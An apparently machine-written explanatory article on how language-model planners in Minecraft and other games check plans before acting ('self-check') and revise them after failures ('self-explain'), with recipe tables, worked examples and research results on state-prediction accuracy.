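# Self-check and self-explain: how language-model game agents test and repair their plans

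## Language-model planners in open-ended games

Self-check and self-explain are two ways for a game-playing agent built around a large language model to find and repair mistakes in its plans. Given a task such as "obtain a diamond", the model writes an ordered list of steps, and other software carries them out in the game. In self-check, before the agent acts, the model looks through the list for a step that cannot work. In self-explain, after a step has failed, the model uses the game's feedback to explain the cause and revise the list. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) introduced the two names in *JARVIS-1*, a paper about an agent that plays Minecraft.

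Minecraft, released by Mojang Studios in 2011, is a sandbox game in which the player explores a randomly generated world of blocks, breaks blocks to collect raw materials, and turns those materials into tools, armour, furniture and machines. Killing a dragon rolls the credits, but play continues afterwards. Researchers call a game like this open-ended. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *MineDojo* that Minecraft has no score to maximise or story to follow, so anyone who wants to test an agent has to write the goals. They wrote thousands, including 1,581 that a program can check from the state of the game, such as surviving for a set number of days or crafting a gold pickaxe, and 1,560 creative tasks that have no simple test, such as racing on the back of a pig. The planning research covered here sticks almost entirely to goals that a program can check, usually obtaining a given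 item within a time limit.

That is harder than it sounds because there are thousands of items, each with its own recipe or conditions for collecting it.

### From a log to a diamond

The best-known goal is the diamond. It goes back to the MineRL competition, an annual contest in training agents from limited experience, and to the dataset of human play behind it. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019), in *MineRL*, called the game "deeply hierarchical" and drew graphs of which item players obtained immediately before which other. The competition paid a reward the first time an agent obtained each of twelve items. As Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *JueWu-MC*, list them, the rewards run from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. With the recipes filled in, the twelve look like this:

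| Item | What goes into it | Tool or station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | chop a tree | none |
| Planks | 1 log makes 4 | none |
| Sticks | 2 planks make 4 | none |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | none |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Cobblestone | mine stone | wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
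| Iron ore | mine it | stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | 1 iron ore | furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Diamond | mine it, deep underground | iron pickaxe |

The right-hand column shows why the task is hard. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent cannot dig cobblestone before it has a wooden pickaxe, and every later item depends on cobblestone. Having too few of an item also blocks progress. The route takes eleven cobblestone, three for the pickaxe and eight for the furnace. An agent that stops at ten cannot make the furnace, so it cannot get iron or a diamond. Three logs should cover the wood. They make twelve planks, of which four go into the table, three into the wooden pickaxe and four into two batches of sticks. This count is slightly off because the furnace also burns fuel, which the published plans leave out.

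*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEPS, an earlier Minecraft agent from much the same team as JARVIS-1. The paper puts the chain at 13 or more steps, which must be done in the right order. Its appendix gives 12, probably because it counts each kind of step once and a real plan repeats some, such as making sticks. The tabletop robot tasks used for comparison rarely need more than a few steps in a row.

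*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that records each goal as an object, a count, the materials, the tool and a note of background knowledge. The agent then treats each material and tool as a goal too, and repeats this until it reaches items that need neither. For a diamond, this produces a tree with the diamond at the root and logs among the leaves. A post-order traversal, which visits everything an item needs before the item itself, gives a workable order.

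### Planner, controller and sub-goal

Language-model agents for Minecraft commonly split the work between a planner and a controller. The planner is the language model, which turns a task *T* into an ordered list of sub-goals *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ. The controller is a separate program or learned policy, written π(*a* | *s*, *g*), that carries out one sub-goal at a time by choosing each action *a* based on the current game state *s* and sub-goal *g*.

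Controllers vary between agents. JARVIS-1 uses STEVE-1, a neural network that follows short text instructions, for mining, while the game environment executes crafting and smelting directly. Zhu and colleagues wrote their controller by hand as a set of scripts.

A sub-goal is one step of a plan. It has an object, a quantity and, where needed, materials and a tool. JARVIS-1 writes its plans as short Python-like programs, one sub-goal per line. In that notation, a plan for a stone pickaxe looks like this:

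```
mine(obj = {"log":3}, tool = None)                 # cut wood from nearby trees
craft(obj = {"planks":12}, materials = {"log":3}, tool = None)          # turn logs into planks
craft(obj = {"crafting_table":1}, materials = {"planks":4}, tool = None)    # make a table
craft(obj = {"stick":4}, materials = {"planks":2}, tool = None)         # make sticks
craft(obj = {"wooden_pickaxe":1}, materials = {"planks":3, "stick":2}, tool = "crafting_table")  # first pickaxe
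mine(obj = {"cobblestone":3}, tool = "wooden_pickaxe")       # dig stone
craft(obj = {"stone_pickaxe":1}, materials = {"cobblestone":3, "stick":2}, tool = "crafting_table")  # better pickaxe
```

JARVIS-1 makes a second call to the language model to split each line of the plan into its parts. For mining steps, the line's comment becomes the text instruction for the controller.

Each line has a precondition, which must be true before the agent can carry it out, and an effect, which is what the line changes. Most preconditions and effects concern the inventory, the items the agent holds and their quantities. A craft line that uses *m*(*x*) of each material *x* requires *I*(*x*) ≥ *m*(*x*) for every material, where *I*(*x*) is the number of item *x* in the inventory. If the line lists a tool, it also requires *I*(tool) ≥ 1. Crafting subtracts the materials and adds the new object, but does not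 use up the crafting table. A mine line requires only the tool and adds what the agent digs up.

The notation captures the recipes well but includes almost nothing about the surroundings. The line doesn't show that mining also requires the material, such as cobblestone, iron or diamond, to be within reach, or that pickaxes wear out.

Environment feedback is the information a game returns after an action. In DEPS, it is mainly which steps succeeded, which one failed, and the current inventory. Zhu and colleagues also give their planner the reason for a failure, which makes diagnosis much easier. Wang and colleagues present the JARVIS-1 planner's ability to work out the reason without this help as a strength.

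The inventory report is useful even when nothing has gone wrong, because the agent's actual inventory can differ from what the plan predicts. In one DEPS log, the agent should have had three planks left after making its wooden pickaxe, but the game reported seven, along with five blocks of dirt.

### Why a plan written once goes wrong

A language model can write such plans because people have written so much about Minecraft. Fan and colleagues collected more than 6,000 wiki pages and 340,000 Reddit posts on the game, and models trained on web text learn a lot of this material. Early planners therefore queried the model once, at the start of the game, and followed its plan to the end.

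The longer a plan is, the less likely its first draft is to be free of mistakes, partly because of simple probability. If a model gets each sub-goal right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a plan of *K* sub-goals is flawless with probability *p*ᴷ, which is about 0.51 for *p* = 0.95 and *K* = 13. Real errors cluster, since a model with a wrong recipe for furnaces will get every furnace plan wrong, but longer plans are still more likely to contain a mistake, as Wang and colleagues also point out about DEPS.

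They also print a full log in which the plan itself is wrong. Asked for a diamond, the planner produced eight steps. It planned to mine two cobblestone and then craft a stone pickaxe, which takes three. After that it went straight for the diamond with the stone pickaxe and skipped iron altogether. Seven steps failed before the agent had a plan it could finish. The causes, in order, were a cobblestone too few for the pickaxe, the wrong pickaxe for diamond, no furnace, too few cobblestone for the furnace, no crafting table specified for the furnace, one iron ingot where the recipe takes three, and no sticks. None of this had anything to do with bad luck in the world. Anyone with the recipes could have found every one of these mistakes before the agent moved. (The planner was Codex, an early OpenAI model. A current model would probably make fewer errors of this kind.)

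A plan can also follow every recipe and still fail because of the agent's surroundings. A bed needs wool, which is normally quick to get by killing a sheep, and a village may have beds the agent can take. In an example from the DEPS paper, the agent can't reach a sheep or a village within three minutes of play, so it does better to kill a spider and make wool from the string it drops. The surroundings can also change while the agent is carrying out its plan. Wang and colleagues tested a planner that wrote its plan once and never checked the situation again. They trace many of its failures to events such as a tool breaking or the agent wandering into a new biome, a region with its own terrain, plants and animals.

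A plan can also fail because of the controller. In DEPS, the controller was a neural network trained to imitate recorded play, and Wang and colleagues measured how often it succeeded at each skill. With an iron pickaxe, the correct tool, it mined a diamond in 35% of attempts, each up to 12,000 game steps long. It never did so with a stone pickaxe, because that sub-goal was wrong. The iron-pickaxe sub-goal was sound, but the controller still failed or ran out of time in about two-thirds of attempts. The JARVIS-1 team also reports that the controller was often the bottleneck on diamond tasks.

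Both planning and control contribute to failures in Minecraft. The DEPS paper tests an existing language-model planner in Minecraft and in two simpler simulated environments, a household and a robot's tabletop. Even with an ideal controller that carried out each sub-goal on request, the planner succeeded far less often in Minecraft than in the other two. With the learned controller, its success rate in Minecraft fell further.

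These failures can look identical to the planner, which may receive the report "Step failed, no diamond in inventory" whether the agent used the wrong pickaxe, found no diamonds, or had everything it needed and ran out of time. The remedies differ, however. Checking a plan against the recipes can catch the missing cobblestone before the agent sets out, but not a missing sheep unless the planner has some information about what is nearby. When a controller fails to carry out a sound step, it may be better to try again, since rewriting the plan would then waste a call to the model and might introduce a new mistake.

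### Where the two mechanisms come from

Methods for repairing plans came before methods for testing them. In July 2022 Huang and colleagues published Inner Monologue, the robot-planning method used in the comparison above, which gives the language model feedback during a task on whether the last step succeeded and what is in the scene. Wang and colleagues found that its errors still accumulated over long Minecraft tasks, and argued that a report of success or failure alone is often too little to fix a faulty plan. Their DEPS method, from February 2023, has the model explain why a step failed before it plans again.

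Two other papers followed within weeks. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues (March 2023), has an agent write a short lesson after a failed attempt and consult it before the next one. In April, Chen and colleagues published a method for teaching language models to debug their own programs. This method extends easily to game agents that write their plans as short programs, though the paper is not about games.

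JARVIS-1, which appeared in November 2023, combines self-check and self-explain. The planner checks its draft before the controller starts on it, and if a step fails, the planner explains the failure and revises the plan. Wang and colleagues compare self-check to self-debugging and cite Reflexion for self-explain. However, the self-explain prompt is nearly word for word the explainer prompt from DEPS, including the same three worked examples, so the team's own earlier agent is the more direct source. JARVIS-1 adds the check before execution, but it also adds a memory of plans that had worked before, which makes it harder to tell how much of its improvement over DEPS comes from the check.

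## Self-check: simulating a plan before carrying it out

To self-check a plan in JARVIS-1, Wang and colleagues give the finished draft back to the same language model with a different prompt. The model goes through the plan step by step, predicting what the agent will then have in its inventory and checking whether that is enough for the next step.

The paper's appendix prints the prompt. It has a one-line instruction to check the plan and a single worked example, which gives the agent's inventory, its biome, the task, a plan and a model answer. The answer takes the steps in order and ends by naming the step that will fail and the reason. Written as an algorithm, the procedure is:

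```
s(1) = current inventory
for k = 1 to K:
    if s(k) lacks the tool, or enough materials, for step k:
        report step k and what is missing
        revise the plan and start again from s(1)
    s(k+1) = s(k) - materials(k) + products(k)
report that the agent can finish the plan
```

Here *s*(*k*) is the predicted inventory just before step *k*, and the subtraction and addition apply to each item separately. Tools do not count as materials.

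The line about revising is partly a guess. The appendix has prompts for planning, checking and explaining failures, but none for rewriting a plan that has failed its check, and the paper doesn't specify whether the planner also checks the new draft. The worked example doesn't show whether the model should continue after it finds a fault, because the faulty step is the last one. Stopping there is the sensible reading, since every later prediction would start from an inventory the agent won't have.

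### A wooden axe from an empty inventory

In the prompt's example, the agent stands in the plains with no items and must get a wooden axe. The draft plan has four steps.

| Step | What it requires | Predicted inventory afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine 3 logs | nothing | 3 logs |
| Craft 12 planks | 3 logs | 12 planks |
| Craft 4 sticks | 2 planks | 10 planks, 4 sticks |
| Craft a wooden axe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, crafting table | fails: no crafting table |

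The model answer stops here. Crafting a table from 4 planks just before the axe repairs the plan and leaves 6 planks, 4 sticks and the table. The axe then takes 3 planks and 2 sticks, so the agent finishes with an axe, a table, 3 planks and 2 sticks. The JARVIS-1 planning prompt includes this same five-step plan as a good example. The team apparently made the faulty draft by deleting the line for the table and changing the axe's tool to "null".

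The plan's line for the axe lists 3 planks, 2 sticks and "null" for the tool, and the predicted inventory has 10 planks and 4 sticks, so a program that compared the two would let the step pass. The model answer identifies the fault only because it includes a fact missing from the plan, that an axe requires a crafting table. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), which classifies the ways agents use predictive models, lists simulating an action and verifying its feasibility as separate functions. Self-check does both in one answer. The simulation is arithmetic, and the verification depends on how well the model remembers the rules of the game.

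The model answer also contains mistakes. In the third step, 2 planks produce 4 planks instead of 4 sticks. Taken literally, this would leave the agent with 14 planks and no sticks, though the next sentence gets the count right. In the last step the axe becomes a pickaxe, which does no harm because the two tools have the same recipe. (The planning prompt has the reverse mix-up, where the user asks for a pickaxe and gets a plan for an axe.) Language models tend to pick up an example's format more than its details, so these mistakes may not have mattered. Still, the model's only demonstration of checking is a careless one, and the plan in it fails. The prompt has no example of a sound plan that passes, which could tilt the model towards finding faults.

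### Why check before acting

The argument for checking first rests on four premises:

1. The model can predict the agent's inventory after each step.
2. The model notices when a predicted inventory does not meet a step's precondition.
3. The model can repair the faulty step without breaking the rest of the plan.
4. The check costs less than the failure it prevents.

The model has to predict the inventory correctly at nearly every step, because each prediction builds on the one before. If it miscounts the planks early on, every later check will use the wrong number. Noticing a violated precondition is a separate ability, since a model could track the inventory correctly and still forget that a step requires a crafting table.

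Language models don't always follow the rules they are given. *PSALM-V* (2025), which describes an agent for interactive visual environments, reports that its language model still proposed actions that broke preconditions written in its prompt. This is a reason to check a draft plan, but also a reason to doubt that the same model should do the checking. The PSALM-V agent instead uses a symbolic check, which tests the first five actions against the current list of rules. If one breaks a rule, the agent samples a replacement, and repeats this until it has five valid actions in a row.

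A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. Suppose the axe plan had started with two logs. The agent would have 8 planks, then 6 planks and 4 sticks, and the check would find the same fault as before, a missing table. Adding the table would now use 4 of the 6 planks and leave 2, but the axe takes 3. The plan also needs another log in its first line, which the planner would discover only by running the check again on the repaired plan.

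To illustrate the effort a flawed plan can waste, Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts digging underground without enough wood and has to return to the surface. This can easily happen. An agent that sets out for a diamond with three logs has to smelt three iron ingots but has only one plank to spare for fuel. If it finds no coal, it has to burn the plank, which smelts only one ingot and leaves the agent two short, far below the nearest tree.

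Getting back to the surface is slow. The scripted agent of Zhu and colleagues, for example, walks back to where it dug down and climbs by placing dirt under its feet. It then has to find a tree and dig down again. In JARVIS-1, all of this counts toward the limit for diamond tasks, which is 36,000 game steps, or half an hour of play. The check takes one call to the model and uses none of those steps, provided the game waits for the answer.

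The prompt's example makes a much weaker case for self-check. If an agent tries to craft an axe without a table, the action fails at once, but the agent still has its 10 planks and can make the table on the spot. Here the check saves one failed action and one round of replanning, but it requires a model call for every plan, including the sound ones. Checking is most useful just before steps that are hard to undo, such as going underground. The JARVIS-1 team seems to have had doubts about the extra calls too, since the README of its released code lists self-check as removed "for efficient planning", according to the copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

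### Worn tools, missing sheep and wrong recipes

The simulation tracks only whether a pickaxe is in the inventory, but in the game an iron pickaxe breaks after mining 250 blocks. Digging straight down from level 64 to level 12, where diamonds are common, uses 52 of those 250 blocks. The remaining 198 are enough for a tunnel two blocks high and about 100 blocks long. If the agent finds no diamond along the way, the pickaxe breaks and the agent is stuck, even though every step of its plan passed the check.

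Tool wear is hard to predict from a plan because the plan doesn't include the number of blocks the agent will mine. "Mine 1 diamond" can take sixty blocks or six hundred. If the block count were known, it would be easy to add wear to the state by giving each tool a number and subtracting one for every block. JARVIS-1 would also lack the damage on spare tools, because the game reports damage only for the item in the agent's hand and lists spare tools in the inventory by type and quantity.

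*SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans that involve handling food, uses a fuller simulation. Its executor tests the preconditions of each action, much as self-check does, but it also tracks changes that cause no immediate failure, such as contamination spreading from one item to another. After the last step, it scans the final state for problems the plan never resolved, such as an appliance left on. JARVIS-1 does not simulate tool wear in this way. When a pickaxe breaks, the planner makes a new plan from the current inventory, and the agent crafts another.

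The simulation also can't predict whether a gathering step will fail, because the update rule assumes that every such step succeeds. A white bed takes three wool and three planks, and when the plan has a step for killing three sheep, the simulation adds three wool. The prompt includes the biome, so a model could flag a plan to find sheep in a desert, but it can't determine whether there are sheep nearby in the plains. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, JARVIS-1 obtained white wool in 82% of 34 attempts and a white bed in 50% of 36, although a correct plan for either would pass an inventory check every time.

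Even when Zhu and colleagues tested their agent without a time limit, it crafted a furnace in every game but obtained a cactus in only 25% of games, a pumpkin in 15% and a melon in 10%. They attribute the low rates to the fact that these plants grow only in some biomes.

For DEPS, Wang and colleagues built a separate component for this, the selector. It is a neural network, trained on recorded play, that predicts from the agent's current view how many game steps each candidate goal would take. The selector gives each goal a probability proportional to exp(−μ(*g*, *s*)), where μ(*g*, *s*) is the predicted number of steps for goal *g* in state *s*, so it strongly favours the goals that are quickest to reach. In a savanna, for example, it picks acacia trees over oaks. Unlike the inventory simulation, the selector takes into account how long things take.

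The most awkward case is a recipe that the model has wrong, because the same error then affects both the plan and the check. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, what an agent needs to obtain an iron nugget, a small piece of metal that players make from an iron ingot. The model listed one iron ore and a crafting table, and the plan was to dig down and mine the nugget. If an agent holding two iron ore and a crafting table checked the plan against that recipe, the plan would pass, because the precondition is met and the predicted inventory gains a nugget. The plan fails in the game because there are no iron nuggets in the ground.

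The model gave the same wrong answer again after the researchers showed it the failed attempt and correct recipes for similar items. It also repeated its recipe for charcoal, which used eight logs and no furnace, although charcoal is made by smelting logs in a furnace.

This model named the right ingredients for only 23% of 75 Minecraft items, and the right ingredients in the right quantities for 8%. It also underestimated quantities on average, which is worse for a self-check than overestimating them, because the plan passes and the agent then runs short of materials.

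A check can help with a slip, where the model has the right rule but failed to apply it while drafting. It can do very little about a false belief. If planning and checking each went wrong independently on one recipe in ten, only one error per hundred recipes would get past both. If the same false belief causes both to go wrong, the rate is still one in ten. The value of self-check therefore depends on which kind of error is more common. The long diamond log from DEPS suggests that many errors were slips. The planner worked out its mistakes from little more than the name of the failed step and the current inventory, so it must already have had most of the recipes.

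Larger models have fewer false beliefs about popular games. *Mars* (2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. That advantage can disappear when the rules change. *Mars* also tests agents in versions of Crafter whose rules go against common sense, and in one type of altered world, giving the model the usual Crafter knowledge made its results worse.

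Lee and colleagues ran a similar test in a text-only version of Minecraft where every valid action succeeds. An agent that asked the model to correct its recipes after failures ended up with the right recipe for 57% of 67 items under the normal rules, and 30% when the recipes were altered. A method that used a program to revise the recipes, based on what had worked and failed in the game, reached 97% in both cases. The model in this test had feedback from real failures, which is not available for a check made before the first move.

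The obvious remedy is to supply the recipes from outside the model. Zhu and colleagues retrieve them from a database and the Minecraft wiki, and instruct the model to rely on that text over its own knowledge when it sets out a goal. JARVIS-1 could take them from its memory of successful plans, since the game has already accepted every recipe in them. But the check prompt printed in the paper contains only the inventory, biome, task and plan.

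### Reasoning, rehearsal and live testing

Self-check resembles the step-by-step reasoning that many planners already do while they write. The planner of Zhu and colleagues first writes its thoughts on the plan, then a list of actions, each with an "expectation" field that describes the expected result. In principle this output contains everything a check needs, but the model writes the expectations along with the actions, from top to bottom. If it gets to the axe and there is no table, it can still add one. If the first line called for only two logs and the plan needs more, it can't go back and change that line. Self-check works on a finished draft, so a shortage at the last step can lead to a change in the first.

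This distinction is less clear in newer models that reason at length before answering. They can draft, test and rewrite a plan before they output anything, so a separate check may add little.

The simulation doesn't have to come from the planner itself. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes tool-calling agents that first send their calls to a separate world model, which returns a simulated result. The agent revises its plan until it looks viable or the agent reaches a set limit. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), which uses the classic block-stacking puzzle, gives the agent a tool that tests a whole sequence of actions against the rules without moving the blocks. In Minecraft, *MineNPC-Task* (2026) shows the human player a one-line preview of the plan and the results of precondition checks before the agent starts. In all three, mistakes at this stage don't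 affect the agent's environment.

Self-check tests a plan against the model's beliefs about the rules, whereas trying the plan in the real game can also reveal errors in those beliefs. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and the agent writes a program that imitates the game. It then runs its plan in the program and in the real game at the same time, and stops as soon as the two screens differ. The agent is instructed to treat any difference as a fault in the program and fix it before going on. This kind of test would have exposed the error in the iron nugget recipe at the first attempt.

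*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter version that falls between self-check and live testing. Its agent writes up to five actions at a time, most with a short description of the expected result. After each action, a separate component compares the description with what happened. If they don't match, the agent drops the remaining actions and plans again.

In one example, the agent tries to put a glass cup into a closed oven. An agent without the comparison then switches on the oven. On ALFWorld, a text-based household benchmark, the method scored 88.6 out of 100, almost the same as an agent that called the model before every action (88.8), and used 35% fewer tokens, weighted by price. An agent that wrote its actions in batches without the comparison scored 83.6.

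The comparison happens after the action, so it cannot prevent a mistake that is hard to undo, a limitation noted in the paper. For example, an agent without enough wood would discover the shortage only after it had gone underground.

The method also makes no prediction for actions such as looking around or examining an object, because the agent takes them to find out something it doesn't know. The method drops any other actions planned after them in the same batch, since the model wrote those without that information. Searching for sheep is this kind of action. A planner can simulate using the wool, but it can't tell whether there will be any until the agent has looked.

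## How accurately a language model predicts the results of its plan

The first premise of self-check is that the model can predict the agent's inventory after each step. This is demanding because a model that predicts almost every step correctly can still be wrong about the plan.

### How small errors add up

If a model simulating a plan predicts each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ, the same formula as for a flawless first draft. The table gives this probability for 13 steps, about the length of a diamond plan, and for 20 steps.

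| Accuracy on one step | All 13 steps right | All 20 steps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

To get 20 steps right nine times out of ten, a model needs an accuracy of about 99.5% on single steps.

Prediction errors are only approximately independent. They cluster, as mistakes in writing a plan do, which leaves more simulations free of errors. If all the errors fell in one plan out of twenty, the other nineteen simulations would be perfect, however long the plans were. Errors also carry forward, since a model that applies the right rule to a wrong state gets a wrong result. This does limited damage in an inventory, where a model that counts one plank too many and makes no other mistake is still only one plank off ten steps later. It does more damage in games where an action's effect depends on the state, such as whether a door is locked.

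Many errors also make no difference to the check, which only has to decide whether each step has the materials and tool it needs. If the agent will have 12 cobblestone and the model predicts 14, a furnace that takes 8 passes either way. If the agent will have 7 and the model predicts 8, the plan passes the check and fails in the game. An undercount can make the model report a shortage that doesn't exist. When a plan has plenty of spare material, the check can be right even if the predicted amounts are wrong, so *p*ⁿ underestimates how often the check is right.

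### Tracking a state through several actions

In *What's the Plan?*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) gave seven language models a starting state and a sequence of actions, and asked them to predict the final state. The tests used five classic planning puzzles with exact rules, such as stacking blocks or ferrying cars between docks. GPT-4 Turbo did best, getting the final state right in 69% of cases on average, and Llama 3 came second with 39%. Scores depended heavily on the puzzle. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90% on the ferry puzzle but only 16% on Depots, which has many more types of object.

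Averaged over the models, the success rate fell by about 80% between one action and seven. The formula above gives a fall of that size when *p* is about 0.76. Llama 3 did as well as GPT-4 Turbo on single actions, and a gap appeared only in longer sequences, so a test of single actions would have missed it.

Hirsch and colleagues also looked through 30 of the mistakes and found two common kinds. Sometimes the model put an object in two places at once, such as a ball that was both in the robot's grip and in a room. Sometimes it ignored an action, for example by predicting that a door was still locked after the robot had unlocked it. In Minecraft, the equivalent of the first mistake would be counting planks as still in the inventory after the agent has made them into a table, which can hide a shortage.

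Those models are now old. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent ones, most of them the smaller and cheaper versions in their families, on six simulated worlds where some processes run on their own and other characters act. In one part of the test, the model predicted successive stretches of time without ever seeing what had really happened. A program then scored the predicted changes against the true ones by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented changes. When the models had the rules in writing, the average score fell from 0.68 to 0.44 over the run. When they had only a general description of each process, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04.

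The second pair of numbers partly reflects missing information, because the description left out details that the models could only guess. But the models also often predicted correctly which rules would take effect and still got the resulting values wrong. The decline appeared both with and without the rules. The ranking of the models is less certain, because five of the eight did only a reduced set of runs.

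*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on single steps and whole procedures on websites and desktop software. In the first test, three models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and two versions of Claude Sonnet, saw a page and an action and chose which of two pages would come next. They chose correctly in 77% to 86% of 100 cases, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second test, they wrote a complete plan for each of 40 tasks, and a separate call to a language model compared each plan with a tutorial. Only 50% to 65% of the plans matched.

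The drop may not come from compounding error, because the two tests measure different things. In the second, the model writes a plan but never predicts a state, so the plan may fail because the model doesn't know where a button is. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the three models tested and got the highest score. Another of their experiments gives better evidence of compounding error. In it, an agent simulated some steps ahead before choosing each action. Its success rate rose at first as it looked further ahead, then declined once it looked more than two steps ahead.

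### Text games and crafting

Text games are a closer match for Minecraft planning because the model reads a description of the state, as it reads an inventory, and the game applies fixed rules. The ByteSized32-State-Prediction benchmark contains 76,369 state transitions from 31 such games. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on this task. The trained model predicted the next state correctly in 74% of cases where the action changed nothing and 33% of cases where it changed something. Self-check depends on the second kind of prediction, because every crafting step changes the inventory.

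*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, reports that even strong models do only modestly on the harder state changes in this benchmark, particularly those that involve arithmetic or that the player did not cause. The trouble with arithmetic is discouraging for self-check, which simulates a plan almost entirely through arithmetic, although adding and subtracting planks is easy.

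In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model could predict a game's reply word for word. Their tests included the household benchmark ALFWorld, the school science experiments in SciWorld, and the TextWorld family of text adventures.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% |
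| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% |

The scores without examples are low partly because of wording. A model can know that the drawer is now open and still phrase the reply differently from the game, and three examples show it the phrasing without teaching it many rules. In the last row, Qwen2.5-7B, which is far smaller than the other two models, predicted two of the games almost perfectly after training on 40,000 recorded runs of each game. So these games are predictable, and the large models fell short mainly because they didn't know them well enough. But even at 98.6% accuracy per step, a model has only about a 75% chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly.

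In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed three language models a few examples and asked each to predict a game's next message. On TextCraft, a crafting game that uses Minecraft recipes, the predictions scored between 0.76 and 0.78 on word overlap, compared with an average of about 0.65 over all seven games in the study. When the researchers fed one model's predictions back to it for five steps, its average over the seven games fell only from 0.64 to 0.59. This drop is much smaller than *p*ⁿ would suggest, but word overlap is a lenient measure, since a message with the wrong number of planks shares nearly all its words with the right one.

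The same researchers then used the predictions to choose actions. An agent proposed several actions, a predictor described what each would lead to, and the agent picked one. On TextCraft, the agent succeeded in 93.8% of games without a predictor, which left little room for improvement, and in 95.8% with a language model as predictor. Predictions closer to the game's wording didn't lead to better choices. A fine-tuned predictor with a word overlap of 0.94 lowered the success rate to 86.5%, while a predictor written as a program reached 95.8% with an overlap of only 0.28. An agent choosing what to craft needs to know which recipes will work but doesn't need the game's exact words, and the same is true of a planner checking its own plan.

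### Plans that succeed only in the simulation

A model may also err more often in one direction than the other. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders that all take effect at once. The researchers gave a language model the current board and asked it to predict the next one.

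Even when given every player's orders, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted the whole board correctly only 40.5% of the time, while a simple rule that treats every order as successful got 51.1%. GPT-6 Sol's F1 for individual units was 96%, but a board has many units, and one mistake makes the whole prediction wrong. When it knew only one player's orders, it got 7.5% of the boards right. After fine-tuning, a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, got 65.1% right with every player's orders and 20.8% with only one player's.

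The difference grew in longer simulations. After five turns with all the orders known, GPT-6 Sol had an F1 of 83% when it worked from its own predictions and 96% when it saw the true board each turn. When it had to guess the other players' orders, its F1 scores were 54% and 87%.

Ni and colleagues then had an agent play against six computer opponents, both in the game engine and in a language model's simulation of it. They counted a game as a success if, after ten phases, the agent had at least as many supply centres, the territories that players compete for, as it started with. When the language model had to guess the opponents' orders, the agent succeeded more often in games simulated by GPT-6 Sol or the fine-tuned models than in the engine. But when the researchers replayed the orders from those simulated games in the engine, they succeeded far less often than orders the agent had made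 while playing in the engine. Replayed orders also did worse when the simulating model had known the opponents' orders, though by less.

The agent sampled up to ten sets of orders and picked the one with the best predicted result. As the number of options grew, the predicted gain grew too, but the real gain hardly changed unless the model knew the other players' orders. This usually happens when someone picks the best of many noisy estimates, because the winner tends to be one whose result was overestimated. Self-check can have the same problem. If a planner revises its draft until the simulation shows no fault, it may stop at a plan with a fault that the simulation can't detect.

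Diplomacy is a hard test because nearly everything depends on six opponents whose orders are secret. A Minecraft agent playing alone faces no such uncertainty when it crafts. The closest it comes is when it searches for sheep, iron or diamonds. The inventory simulation treats every search as successful, so it is too optimistic about those steps in much the same way.

Simulated plans work better in games with one player. Li and colleagues let agents play games simulated by their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model, then replayed the actions in the real games. In the three text games above, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as the agents did when they played the real game directly. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figure was only 67%, mainly because the model couldn't know what a search would return. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the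 figure for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

### Whether agents would use better foresight

A perfect simulator would remove prediction errors altogether, but an agent might still get little out of it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this on four kinds of task. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto marked squares. The other two are moving through a 3D scene and handling objects with a robot arm. At every turn the agent could either act or try the action first in an exact copy of the environment. The researchers ran nine models that can read images, and five of them show the range of results:

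| Model | Tasks with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 0.35 | 0.27 |

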